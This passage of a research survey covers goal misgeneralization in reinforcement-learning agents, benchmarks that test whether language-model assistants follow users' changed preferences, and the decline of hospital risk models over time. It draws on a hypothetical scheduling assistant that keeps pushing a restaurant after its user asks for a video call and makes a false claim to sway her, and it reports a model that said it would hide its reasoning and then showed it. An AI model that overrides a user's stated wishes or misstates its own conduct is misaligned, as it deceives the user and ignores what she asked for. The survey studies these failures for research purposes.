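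For comparison, the researchers also flipped the agent's observations upside down. The agent then got stuck near one edge of the map and did nothing coherent. This is capability misgeneralization. It does less damage than pursuing the wrong goal, because an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1, while one that skilfully follows a bad guide scores well below zero.

When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, it receives no sign that it has done anything wrong. The agent with the misleading partner is closer to the scheduler because it gets a penalty and carries on, much as Alice's assistant does after being told "no, please arrange a video call". Both behaviours depend on a condition that had never varied before, the partner's reliability in one case and the safety of restaurants in the other. Shah and colleagues did not design the agent to fail in this way. Their only other candidate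 from outside their own test games is InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting, and they left undecided whether it counts.

The two cases also differ. The agent receives a penalty only as a number among its inputs, whereas Alice says in plain words what she wants instead. The agent also does nothing like arguing or lying. It may also have lacked the skill it needed. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as getting around the world and imitating another agent, but not working out an order by trial and error. If the agent could not easily have learned to do this, its failure was at least partly due to a lack of skill.

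### What remains after retraining

The obvious way to correct a wrong goal is to retrain the agent on the right one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines what remains of the first goal after retraining. Brown and Young used agents that move through small mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained twelve agents on one object each, then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a second object. This gave 108 agents, including the original twelve.

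In the tests, each maze contained two of 24 objects, and each agent played 100 games with each of the 276 possible pairs. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training. The reward in training had concerned only one goal at a time, so the agents could have chosen erratically between two objects.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, so that a larger gap in scores means a more predictable choice. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, where guessing would get about half. This figure excludes near-ties and covers a larger group of 298 agents, including some that had trained with a decoy object in the maze. Many objects attracted the agents only weakly, and a game could end without the agent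 reaching either object in the pair.

Agents trained on one goal and then another generally kept a strong preference for features of the first goal. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage.

Brown and Young explain this with a small mathematical model. Each colour and shape has a value for the agent, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on a goal raises the values of its colour and shape until their sum reaches a required total. In a simplified version with invented numbers, all values start at 0, the required total is 2, and any increase is split equally between colour and shape. Suppose the agent trains first on a red diamond and then on a red cross.

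| | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After further training on the red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. Training adds the remaining 1 by raising the values of red and cross by 0.5 each. Nothing lowers the diamond's value, because the diamond is not part of the new goal. At the end, the red cross is worth 2 and the red diamond 2.5, so the agent still prefers its old goal even though it has learned the new one.

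The full model allows some features to gain value faster than others and training on one feature to affect another. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of comparisons, again excluding near-ties. A version that considered only the last training stage was correct in 77.28%. A version that included every stage but ignored their order was correct in 87.10%, so the earlier training mattered but its order made little difference.

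The usual measure of progress would not reveal the problem to someone retraining a model after the world has changed. After the switch to a new goal, the agents' reward typically dropped and then recovered quickly, and in some cases it did not drop at all. The old preference showed only when the maze also contained something that resembled the old goal. Similarly, Alice's assistant could be retrained until it handled every request for a video call correctly, and it might still steer towards a restaurant when a request left both options open. In Brown and Young's equations, training pushes down the value of an object that resembles the old goal if the object is present during the second stage and earns nothing. As a precaution, the assistant's new data should therefore include restaurants that users turned down as well as calls that they accepted.

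It is uncertain how far this carries over to real assistants. Brown and Young used one small type of network and one training algorithm, tested only in mazes, and trained each agent once. They mention that much longer training might weaken the old values. Language models also learn from a vast body of text before they are trained as assistants, whereas these networks started from random numbers. The study is a good reason to test retrained assistants in situations where the old option is still available, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in them.

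### Goals or spurious correlations

These failures can also be described as reliance on spurious correlations, which hold in the training data but not in general, such as the link between the coin and the right-hand wall. Ngo and colleagues themselves attribute the failures in the small games they discuss to such correlations. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise traces misgeneralization to underspecification and a bias towards simple features. If that accounts for the failures, it is unclear what the word "goal" adds to the explanation.

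The idea of a wrong goal adds very little to some of Shah and colleagues' examples. In one, an image classifier's training pictures of wolves all had snow in them, so it learned to label any picture with snow "wolf" and any other "husky". They suggest that this can be interpreted as having the goal of detecting snow. But a classifier only chooses labels, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it is good at detecting snow or bad at telling wolves from huskies. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, makes a related point about a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the rulers in its training photographs. In practice, a wrong goal often shows up as poor performance, and developers are unlikely to release a system that performs poorly. Langosco and colleagues agree that skill and goal are hard to separate in classifiers. They are easier to separate in a game,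 where one can watch an agent jump over obstacles skilfully on its way to the wrong place.

Hadshar also objects that recording what an agent does can't establish which goal it has learned, or whether it has learned one at all. This applies to the games as well. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on Shah and colleagues' paper, accepts the point in an interview that Hadshar quotes. She calls the term a shorthand and adds, "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something." The CoinRun agent supports her caution. Its actor ran through the wall that its critic valued most, so it would be hard to point to one goal inside the network.

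The reply is that Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour and do not require an inner one. Langosco and colleagues also offer a test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent is heading for a target or that it is only reacting to what is in front of it, and calculates which makes the path more probable. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading to a target's old position were goal-directed. For paths that wandered until they met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. These paths were artificial, produced by fixed rules, and Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes unworkable in larger environments.

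The word "goal" is still useful when it is defined by behaviour. The description "it relied on a spurious correlation" fits both an agent that gets stuck and one that repeatedly follows a bad guide into penalties, although the second does far more harm. Brown and Young's scores also predict an agent's choices between objects it has never seen together, which a list of its past errors would not.

The distinction between goal and skill is still not always clear. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it "a sensible abstraction from a behavioral standpoint" but describes agents that it fits less neatly. These agents propose targets to themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. Judging a target badly is partly a failure of skill, because the agent misjudges what it can do, but it can also lead the agent to pursue the wrong thing.

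Much of the dispute goes away if the correlation is treated as the cause of the behaviour and the goal as a summary of it, and Ngo and colleagues use both descriptions. The remaining disagreement is about the future. Ngo and colleagues expect planning towards internal goals to become much more extensive as systems improve, while Hadshar judged the evidence for harmful goal misgeneralization speculative and had found no case of it outside demonstrations. For Alice's assistant, a spurious correlation is enough to explain the offer of Thai Noodle but not the false claim about vaccines, and none of these experiments shows an agent deceiving anyone to get its way.

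### Why there is no failure rate

The CoinRun agent passed through the wall 114 times out of 114 after training that had left its goal open. This result measures how consistently the agent behaved after such training, but not how often ordinary training leaves an agent's goal open. The percentages in these experiments are therefore not estimates of how often models fail when the world changes.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, and that such examples are little evidence of how likely it is. Their published videos of the CoinRun and monster games include both random selections and hand-picked ones, which are labelled. For their maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues removed the variety that would have prevented the problem. CoinRun is a somewhat more natural case, because the original game already put the coin at the end of the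 level. The agent with the misleading partner is more natural still, but there is no count of how many other agents researchers examined without finding anything similar.

Brown and Young came closest to a systematic survey, since they tried every combination of goals within their chosen set. But they did not define a right answer for the mazes with two objects, so their results show what agents prefer after different kinds of training but cannot give a failure rate for those mazes.

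## Tests of language-model assistants on preferences that have changed

The agents in the game experiments were small networks that learned one task from scratch. A scheduling assistant built today would more likely be a general language model that reads a record of its earlier conversations with Alice. Her old habits would then be in its input, regardless of what it had learned in training.

In 2026, several research teams built benchmarks, or standard sets of questions and tasks, to test how models handle changed preferences. A simulated user reveals a preference, a later event changes it, and the researchers check which preference the model follows. A model shows a belief-update failure if it follows the earlier preference even though later events in its record imply a new one.

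### A change that nobody announces

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes to explore questions Socratically, with one leading to another. She then becomes a chief executive and comes to prefer direct advice, but never says that her preference has changed. When she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, an assistant that answers with more questions is still following her old preference.

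Real chat logs cannot supply such test cases, because nobody can look up what a user really preferred on a given day. Li and colleagues therefore use a program to set what a simulated user prefers at each point over six months and which life events change those preferences. A language model then writes conversations to match. An event that changes the user's preferences changes between two and five related ones, and the user mentions the event without stating any of the new preferences. Some users show the new preference in later conversations, while for others the event is the only evidence of the change.

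The histories of these 360 users average about 163,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a 400-page book. A model reads a user's history and chooses among five replies to that user's latest message. One reply fits the user's current preference, and if that preference has changed, another fits the old preference.

One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she likes stories and imagery. The restaurant then has a fire and she receives a heritage award, and by November she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, nervous about a radio debate the next day, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The correct reply gives her three things to do, while the outdated reply follows her September preference and describes her walking to City Hall at dawn.

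A reader might find the story a good answer to that request. Li and colleagues checked whether the events imply the new preferences by showing three annotators the old preference and what the user had said about the event for each of 60 questions. The majority chose the intended new preference in 86.7% of cases, and all three chose it in 70%. Guessing would give 20%. The annotators' task was easier than the models', since they knew which preference was in question and did not have to find the event in a long history.

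The same team ran a study of real people to decide how often events should change preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants repeatedly described a new experience they had planned, used a seven-point scale to rate six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. An event counted as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this measure, 17.5% of the 470 events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%).

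That figure depends heavily on the threshold, and would be 45.7% at two points and 6.6% at four. All but one of the participants were between 18 and 39, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Ratings may also drift for reasons unrelated to the event. The 17.5% is a reasonable setting for a simulator but not an estimate for the general public. If it is roughly right, an assistant that sticks to the old preferences after an event will usually be correct, which makes it harder to learn when to switch.

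### How often models chose the old preference

Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate expected from random guessing.

These scores are hard to interpret because of how the researchers selected the questions. They gave about 45,000 candidate questions to five models without the full history and kept only the 9.4% that all five answered wrongly. If the models had guessed independently at random, about 33% would have remained, so they could evidently often tell the right reply from the current conversation alone. In the remaining questions, the current conversation suggests a wrong reply, so a model that makes little use of the history can easily do worse than chance.

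On the benchmark, the 25 models averaged 27.9% on preferences that had stayed the same and 25.1% on those that had changed. All 25 did worse on the changed preferences, but the gap is so small that most of the difficulty must come from something else, such as finding the relevant preference at all.

When models answered wrongly about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if the errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Three language models wrote the histories, and almost all of the excess comes from questions from one of them, OpenAI's o3. The outdated reply accounted for 38.2% of the errors on o3's questions, but 25.7% and 24.6% on questions from the other two. The comparison with 25% assumes that a model with no information about the user would choose each of the four wrong replies equally often.

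The excess was larger in other versions of the test. When only three of the five models had to get a question wrong for it to be included, average accuracy was 38.9% and the outdated reply accounted for 54.3% of the errors. That share was 47.7% when the user had last expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, rather than at least a month before. These versions used different sets of questions, so the size of the excess seems to depend a good deal on how the questions are made.

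How often a preference appeared in a user's history does not explain the models' choices. An assistant that had learned to book whatever the user usually books would have followed the more frequent preference. The new preference was more frequent than the old one in about two thirds of the histories, but this did not consistently improve accuracy. On the questions from o3, accuracy was 20.8% when the new preference was more frequent and 34.4% when the old one was. On the questions from Gemini 3 Flash, it was 25.5% and 22.3%, respectively.

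### One sentence about the change

To find out why models fail, Li and colleagues gave 200 of the questions to two much newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They first supplied the full history, then only the conversations in which the user showed the old preference, mentioned the event or showed the new preference. The shorter selection cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens to about 5,300. Finally, they added one sentence to the conversation about the event, in which the user says her preference has changed and states the new one. The table gives percentages of all answers.

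| What the model read | Astra: correct | Astra: old preference | Argon: correct | Argon: old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 29.5 | 63.5 | 19.5 |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 23.5 |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0 | 24.5 | 69.0 | 17.0 |

Neither model did better with the shorter input, which suggests that they had not simply lost track of a long record. The added sentence raised Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Argon's by 11. Both models often failed to draw the right conclusion from evidence that was in their input.

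A model that improves when the user states her wish was failing to infer it, which is closer to having outdated information than to pursuing a wrong goal. Alice's assistant fails differently, because it keeps arguing for the restaurant after she tells it outright that she wants a video call. If it had only failed to infer her wish, it would have made one unsuitable suggestion, which she could have corrected.

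Argon's gain is less certain than Astra's. As a control, the researchers replaced the informative sentence with one about clearing out an email inbox. Astra's accuracy hardly changed, but Argon's rose by 4.6 points, so part of Argon's 11-point gain may be unrelated to the informative sentence's content.

Even with the sentence stating the change, Astra got about half the questions wrong, and it chose the old preference in 48% of those errors. Argon did so in 55% of its errors. Some errors may come from misreading the replies, since the two models could name the preference behind a single reply only about 82% of the time. But misreading alone would not obviously favour the old preference. The models may have given several earlier conversations more weight than one later sentence, or they may have kept to the old preference despite it. The multiple-choice answers do not distinguish between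 these explanations.

Argon did much better on the clearest cases. On the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed on the intended preference, it scored 76.2% with the full history and 83.3% with the change stated. Astra scored 33.3% and 57.1%. At least one leading model can therefore often infer an unannounced change when the implication is obvious to people.

### Why memory tools did not help

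Many assistants search a user's history for relevant passages or keep a separate store of notes, rather than rereading the whole history before each reply. Li and colleagues tried several such methods on the questions about changed preferences, and none clearly improved on using the full history. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.2% when it was given only the ten messages that best matched the question's wording. Searching by similarity of meaning gave slightly lower scores still.

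The message that reveals the change often does not resemble the question. The word-matching search found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for a random selection of the same size. In Alice's case, a search for "meet Bob" would return many messages about dinners at Thai Noodle. It would probably miss a message saying that her mother has started chemotherapy, even though that might be why she now avoids crowded rooms.

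Taking notes in advance did not solve this. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0, a tool that extracts and stores facts from conversations, and 19.3% with the full history. The researchers also told Astra and Argon to write their own notes from the relevant conversations and to record any preference that had changed and why. Answering from these notes, Astra scored 21.5% and Argon 42.0%, both worse than when they read the conversations themselves.

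A separate problem arises when the store contains both the old and new versions of a fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with public facts, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. An ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Murshed then compared two memory systems that always returned the same statement first, nearly always the current one. One of them also returned older versions below it. When the statements had no dates, including the older versions cut one language model's accuracy from 98.3% to 32.7% and another's from 97.9% to 68.4%.

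Showing the year beside each statement almost closed the gap. Without the years, the models had no reliable way to identify the current statement, so their errors are not evidence of a bias toward the older one. Dates would also help Alice's assistant if its store held both "prefers restaurants" and "prefers video calls", but not if nobody had recorded the second preference, as in the HorizonBench cases where the user mentions only an event.

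### The cyclist with a broken leg

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating a model's knowledge from its behaviour. In its main example, a user tells an assistant that he enjoys cycling to work every day and asks about gear. Months later, he says he broke his leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. He doesn't mention cycling again, but the assistant should no longer plan his commute around a bicycle.

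The benchmark has 400 scenarios of two types. In a direct conflict, both statements concern the same fact. For example, a user first gives Seattle as their home, but in a later conversation they are arranging utilities for a new flat in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one fact undermines another, as in the example of the broken leg and cycling. Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers then placed each scenario's two conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

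The model answers three questions about each scenario, in separate runs so that one answer cannot influence the next. The first asks whether the user still commutes by bicycle, to check whether the model recognises the change. The second asks for a maintenance plan on the assumption that the user still rides every day, and the model should reject that premise. The third asks for a commute plan for the week, and the model has to act on the change without a reminder. The table gives the percentage of scenarios each system handled correctly.

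| Conflict and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: recognise | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 91.0 |
| Direct: reject premise | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 78.0 |
| Direct: act | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 32.0 |
| Propagated: recognise | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 89.0 |
| Propagated: reject premise | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
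| Propagated: act | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the highest of any model without a memory tool. Its lead may be overstated, because the same model wrote the test questions and a smaller Gemini model marked the answers, though the marks agreed with human judgements 95.8% of the time. Nearly every system did worse on propagated conflicts than on direct ones, which fits the HorizonBench finding that models struggle to infer what an event implies.

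### Recognising a change and acting on it

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the direct changes but acted on only 71%. So in at least 21% of scenarios, it answered correctly about the change in one run and ignored the change in another. For propagated conflicts, the minimum is 14%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the minimums are 37% for direct changes and 19% for propagated conflicts.

This is similar to the check that would separate outdated information from a wrong goal in Alice's assistant, where a tester asks what the assistant knows and then watches what it does. If a model answers correctly but then acts on the old preference, it is not simply missing the information. But this doesn't show that the model is knowingly acting against the user's current wish. Asking whether the user still cycles prompts the model to look for a reason why he might not, while asking for a commute plan does not, so the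 model may never have connected the broken leg with the commute in the second run.

A stricter test would put both questions in the same conversation. If a model answered that the user could no longer cycle and then recommended a cycle route, its failure would look much more like that of Alice's assistant.

The models did worst at rejecting an outdated premise. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 30% of direct conflicts and 14% of propagated ones, and no other model without a memory tool exceeded 5%. Chao and colleagues find this especially worrying because real requests often contain assumptions an assistant should check.

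However, the request for a maintenance plan says that the user rides every day, and it is the latest statement the model has seen. A broken leg heals, so believing the request is sometimes reasonable. A model that readily goes along with the latest message would also help Alice, because it would arrange the video call as soon as she asked for one.

Some of the propagated conflicts also depend on weak inferences. In one, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The assistant is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but someone on a long trip might say the same thing, so a careful assistant would ask whether the user had moved.

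### Revising memories when new information arrives

Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory tools they tested. On the questions about acting on a change, LightMem retrieved the new information in 67.8% of cases, but 78.6% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. The old entries usually stayed unrevised. When new information arrived, LightMem had the old entry among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

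Their own prototype, CUPMem, updates its stored information about a user before anyone asks a question. It sorts this information into fixed categories, such as health and daily routine. When a new conversation arrives, a language model examines the older entries it might affect and marks each as still valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. The search extends to related categories, so a broken leg recorded under health can lead the system to recheck an entry about commuting. To answer a question, the system relies on the entries still marked as valid and rejects any premise that depends on an outdated one.

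With CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting outdated premises. The combined system acted on only 32% of direct changes and 43% of propagated ones. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4o-mini's alone, but lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's without any memory tool. Marking a memory as outdated evidently does not ensure that the next plan reflects the change.

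Chao and colleagues describe CUPMem as a targeted prototype. Its fixed categories limit the kinds of change it can track, and they tested it on a benchmark they built themselves. Each of their scenarios also contains only one change, whereas a real user's circumstances may change several times or drift slowly.

### When the assistant knows the current preference

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ordering deliveries, choosing local services and booking travel for 56 simulated users whose preferences drifted over time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed about half of the tasks. Even when given the users' current preferences, the two best model families averaged only 52.7% and 51.2%.

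In many of the failures Chen and colleagues examined, the agent had picked a popular or highly rated item over one that suited the user. This resembles a general habit overriding a particular person's wishes. But the tasks also require the agent to use dozens of tools correctly, so the scores can't be used to tell how often a model ignored a preference it had understood. Scores were lower when the agent had to notice that information was missing and then ask the user or look it up. Claude models averaged 27.4% on these tasks and 46.0% on the others. Alice's assistant would need this ability to ask its opening question in the good dialogue.

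*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) more clearly separates choosing a behaviour from carrying it out. Its benchmark, MemPABench, covers users' preferences for how an assistant behaves, such as how much of its reasoning it shows or whether it asks before acting. Four simulated users, based on television characters, each change five of these preferences over four months. For example, a user might start to insist on approving messages after the assistant has sent one too early.

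A model counted as tracking a change only if it chose the right setting both before and after the change. Models without a memory tracked 11.2% of the changes. With the four memory systems, the averages ranged from 10.8% to 25.4%. When the researchers told the models the user's current preference, the models tracked 98.3% of the changes, so most of the failure disappeared, as it did with the added sentence in HorizonBench.

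The models had to declare their chosen setting before the user saw the reply, so the researchers could compare the choice with the reply. Another language model scored how well the replies followed the settings. When a model knew the preference and chose the correct setting, its reply followed that setting well in 95% of cases for 25 of the settings, but in only 60% for the other five, which included short answers and hidden reasoning. In one case, a model chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

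Of all these results, this one comes closest to showing an old habit override a known preference. The model has stated what the user wants, and leaving out three reasons takes no special skill. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the model's default way of replying, which it carries over from training, as Alice's assistant does its restaurants. However, the failure does not require a change in preferences, since a model that always explains itself would also fail a user who had never wanted explanations. It also involves no planning and no attempt to change the user's mind.

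HorizonBench and STALE end after one answer, so neither can test how a model responds when the user rejects that answer. The simulated users in VitaBench 2.0 and MemPABench reply to the agent, and researchers could adapt either benchmark to continue Alice's dialogue. The simulated user would reject a suggestion based on Alice's old preference and say what she wants now. The score would depend on whether the agent then does what she asks and whether anything it says to change her mind is true.

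## Models tested on data from after their training period

The benchmarks on changed preferences used simulated users, so the researchers decided what changed and when. Real records contain changes that nobody planned. In a time-split test, researchers train a model on records up to a certain date and score it on later records.

### Why a random split hides ageing

Developers more often test on a random sample of their records, which covers the same period as the training data. In the invented example of Alice, she prefers restaurants 95% of the time in ordinary times and 5% of the time in a pandemic. If her records cover both 2019 and the spring of 2020, and each request includes whether there is a pandemic, a model trained on a random sample can learn to book restaurants in 2019 and video calls in the pandemic. It will then be right about 95% of the time on the remaining requests. A model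 that trained only on 2019 and always books a restaurant will be right 5% of the time in April 2020. The random split hides this failure because it trains the model on pandemic records that a developer in 2019 would not have had.

Researchers often cannot test models on data from a later period because their datasets have no dates. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets commonly used to compare methods for data in tables. After setting aside those with other faults, they found 53 that might contain changes over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date. They then assembled eight dated datasets from industry, on subjects such as loan defaults and delivery times. The ranking of the methods depended on whether the data were split by date. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees, had a smaller lead when the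 test data came from a later period.

The final test has to use later data, but a random split can still be useful within the earlier data. Developers usually set aside some of the earlier data to choose a model's settings, and *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that choosing this part by date generally gave worse results than choosing it at random. One explanation the paper examines is that when the latest months are set aside, the model learns only from older ones.

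### Discrimination and calibration

Many time-split studies test hospital models that estimate a patient's risk of dying or developing a complication. Such a model can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by their risk of death. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When deaths are rare, researchers often add the AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the patients with the highest predicted risks died. Guessing gives an AUPR equal to the death rate, so if 1% of patients die, an AUPR of 0.2 is far better than chance.

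Calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match the actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 patients with a predicted 10% risk of death will die.

A model's calibration can fail while its discrimination stays the same. In an invented example, a model sorts patients with a certain illness into two groups and assigns each group a single risk of death. A few years later, the illness has become less deadly, but the model has not changed.

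| | Patients | Predicted risk | Deaths | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, high-risk group | 60 | 50% | 30 | 50% |
| Earlier, low-risk group | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| Later, high-risk group | 45 | 50% | 15 | 33% |
| Later, low-risk group | 95 | 10% | 5 | 5% |

In both periods, three quarters of the patients who died were in the high-risk group, compared with one quarter of the survivors. The AUROC is therefore 0.75 in both. But in the later period the model predicts 32 deaths and only 20 patients die. The model is still as useful for deciding whom to see first, though a doctor who sends every patient with a predicted risk above 40% to intensive care will now send many who don't need it.

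### Two studies from one Munich hospital

Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, built models that use information available before an operation to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. They trained XGBoost and neural network models on data from three periods, which all began in June 2014 and ended in March 2020, May 2020 and October 2021 respectively. The table shows how the models trained on the first period performed.

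| Test patients | XGBoost AUROC | XGBoost AUPR | Network AUROC | Network AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 0.951 | 0.144 | 0.942 | 0.187 |
| First wave, April–May 2020 | 0.914 | 0.074 | 0.914 | 0.074 |
| June–September 2020 | 0.931 | 0.150 | 0.907 | 0.160 |
| Second wave, October 2020–May 2021 | 0.944 | 0.177 | 0.958 | 0.193 |
| June–October 2021 | 0.944 | 0.118 | 0.899 | 0.145 |

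Both models did worse in the first wave, when the hospital postponed many planned operations. Emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8% of admissions, and the patients were older and sicker. Performance then largely recovered as the mix of patients moved back towards normal, although nobody had changed the models.

The size of the drop is uncertain. The scores in the first row come from a random split, so they may be too high. The first wave also included only 22 deaths among 2,251 patients, so a few unusual cases could change the AUPR considerably. The error rate among survivors is more reliable because there were far more of them. With a fixed cut-off, the XGBoost model wrongly flagged 7.3% of survivors before the pandemic and 10.6% in the first wave.

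Andonov and colleagues also warn against retraining too early. When they added the first wave to the training data, the AUROC for June to September 2020 was 0.907 for XGBoost and 0.747 for the network, both lower than the older models' scores. They conclude that a model updated during a temporary change may do worse once the change has passed.

The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data. The retrained network also scored 0.877 on held-out patients from its own training period, compared with 0.942 for the older network on patients from its period, so something else may have gone wrong in training. The confidence intervals are also wide. The one around the retrained network's 0.747 runs from 0.608 to 0.887, and the one for the share of deaths the retrained XGBoost model caught runs from 19% to 75%. The second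 is about as wide as one would expect from 13 deaths, although the hospital recorded 61 in those months.

A second study from the same group has a better baseline. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) used an automated tool to build and tune 269 models of six types, trained on 102,666 cases from June 2014 to December 2019. They tested the models on 4,802 patients from January to March 2020 and on patients from April and May 2020. Since both groups came after the training period, the comparison separates the effect of the first COVID-19 wave from that of the ordinary passage of time.

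The models' average AUROC fell from 0.92 in early 2020 to 0.87 in the first wave, and their average AUPR fell from 0.22 to 0.07. They had shown no sign of ageing before the pandemic, since their averages on a random sample held out from the training years were lower than in early 2020, at 0.90 and 0.12. But the rise in AUPR from 0.12 to 0.22 shows how much this measure can change without a pandemic. The first-wave drop was statistically significant across the 269 models, meaning nearly all of them did worse on these particular patients. However, all the models were tested on the same patients, with the same 22 deaths, so the number of models doesn't make the patient sample larger.

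Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried to make the models sturdier in advance:

- They gave older data less weight, with the weight rising steadily from the first day of the record to the last.
- They trained only on the 11,161 cases from the last months of 2019.
- They rescaled the numerical inputs to a common mean and spread.

None of these three methods prevented the drop, which is unsurprising because they only rearrange data from before the pandemic and add no information about what a hospital is like during one. Preferring recent data helps if the recent past resembles the future more than the distant past does, but in December 2019 neither recent nor older data included lockdowns.

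Neither study reports calibration, but the XGBoost model of Andonov and colleagues evidently overestimated the higher risks even before the pandemic. It flagged patients whose predicted probability of death was at least 16%. If these probabilities had been accurate, at least 16% of flagged patients would have died, but only 8.6% did before the pandemic and 6.7% in the first wave. A doctor therefore could not have taken the higher predictions literally in either period.

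### Stable rankings with changing risks

Other hospital studies do report calibration, and several found that it changed more than discrimination. *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability* tested a New York model called NOCOS on patients from the second wave. The model ranked them by risk adequately, with an AUROC of 0.77, but its predicted risks of death were too high. Its calibration intercept, which is 0 when risks are right on average, was −0.50. The true odds of death were therefore about 0.6 times the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 30% corresponded to roughly 21%. Calibration does not always worsen over time, however, and a Dutch model called COPE remained almost perfectly calibrated in second-wave patients from Dutch hospitals, with an intercept of −0.05.

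*Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* found a similar pattern in Barcelona. Between the first and third waves, the average predicted risk of death rose from 18.1% to 23.5%, while the actual death rate stayed close to 20%. The AUROC fell from 0.837 to 0.789, a difference that could be due to chance. Models can also underestimate the risk for later patients. In *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding*, a small study of infections of the heart lining, a model fitted to patients from 2008 to 2017 predicted that 27.3% of later patients would die within 180 days, but 34.7% did. There were only 123 later patients, so this gap could also be due to chance.

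Distribution shift can affect staff by changing how often a model raises alerts. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on later years, up to 2021. The AUROC did not change significantly for any of the three conditions at either hospital. At one hospital, however, the sepsis model would have raised an alert for 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although the share of patients with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Calibration for sepsis and delirium also shifted at that hospital.

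The rise in alerts began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to the growing amount of information in each patient's record. They found no significant loss in the models' usefulness for decisions and no deterioration during the pandemic. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus, a company that sells hospital software, but they did report the rise in alerts, which is an unfavourable result.

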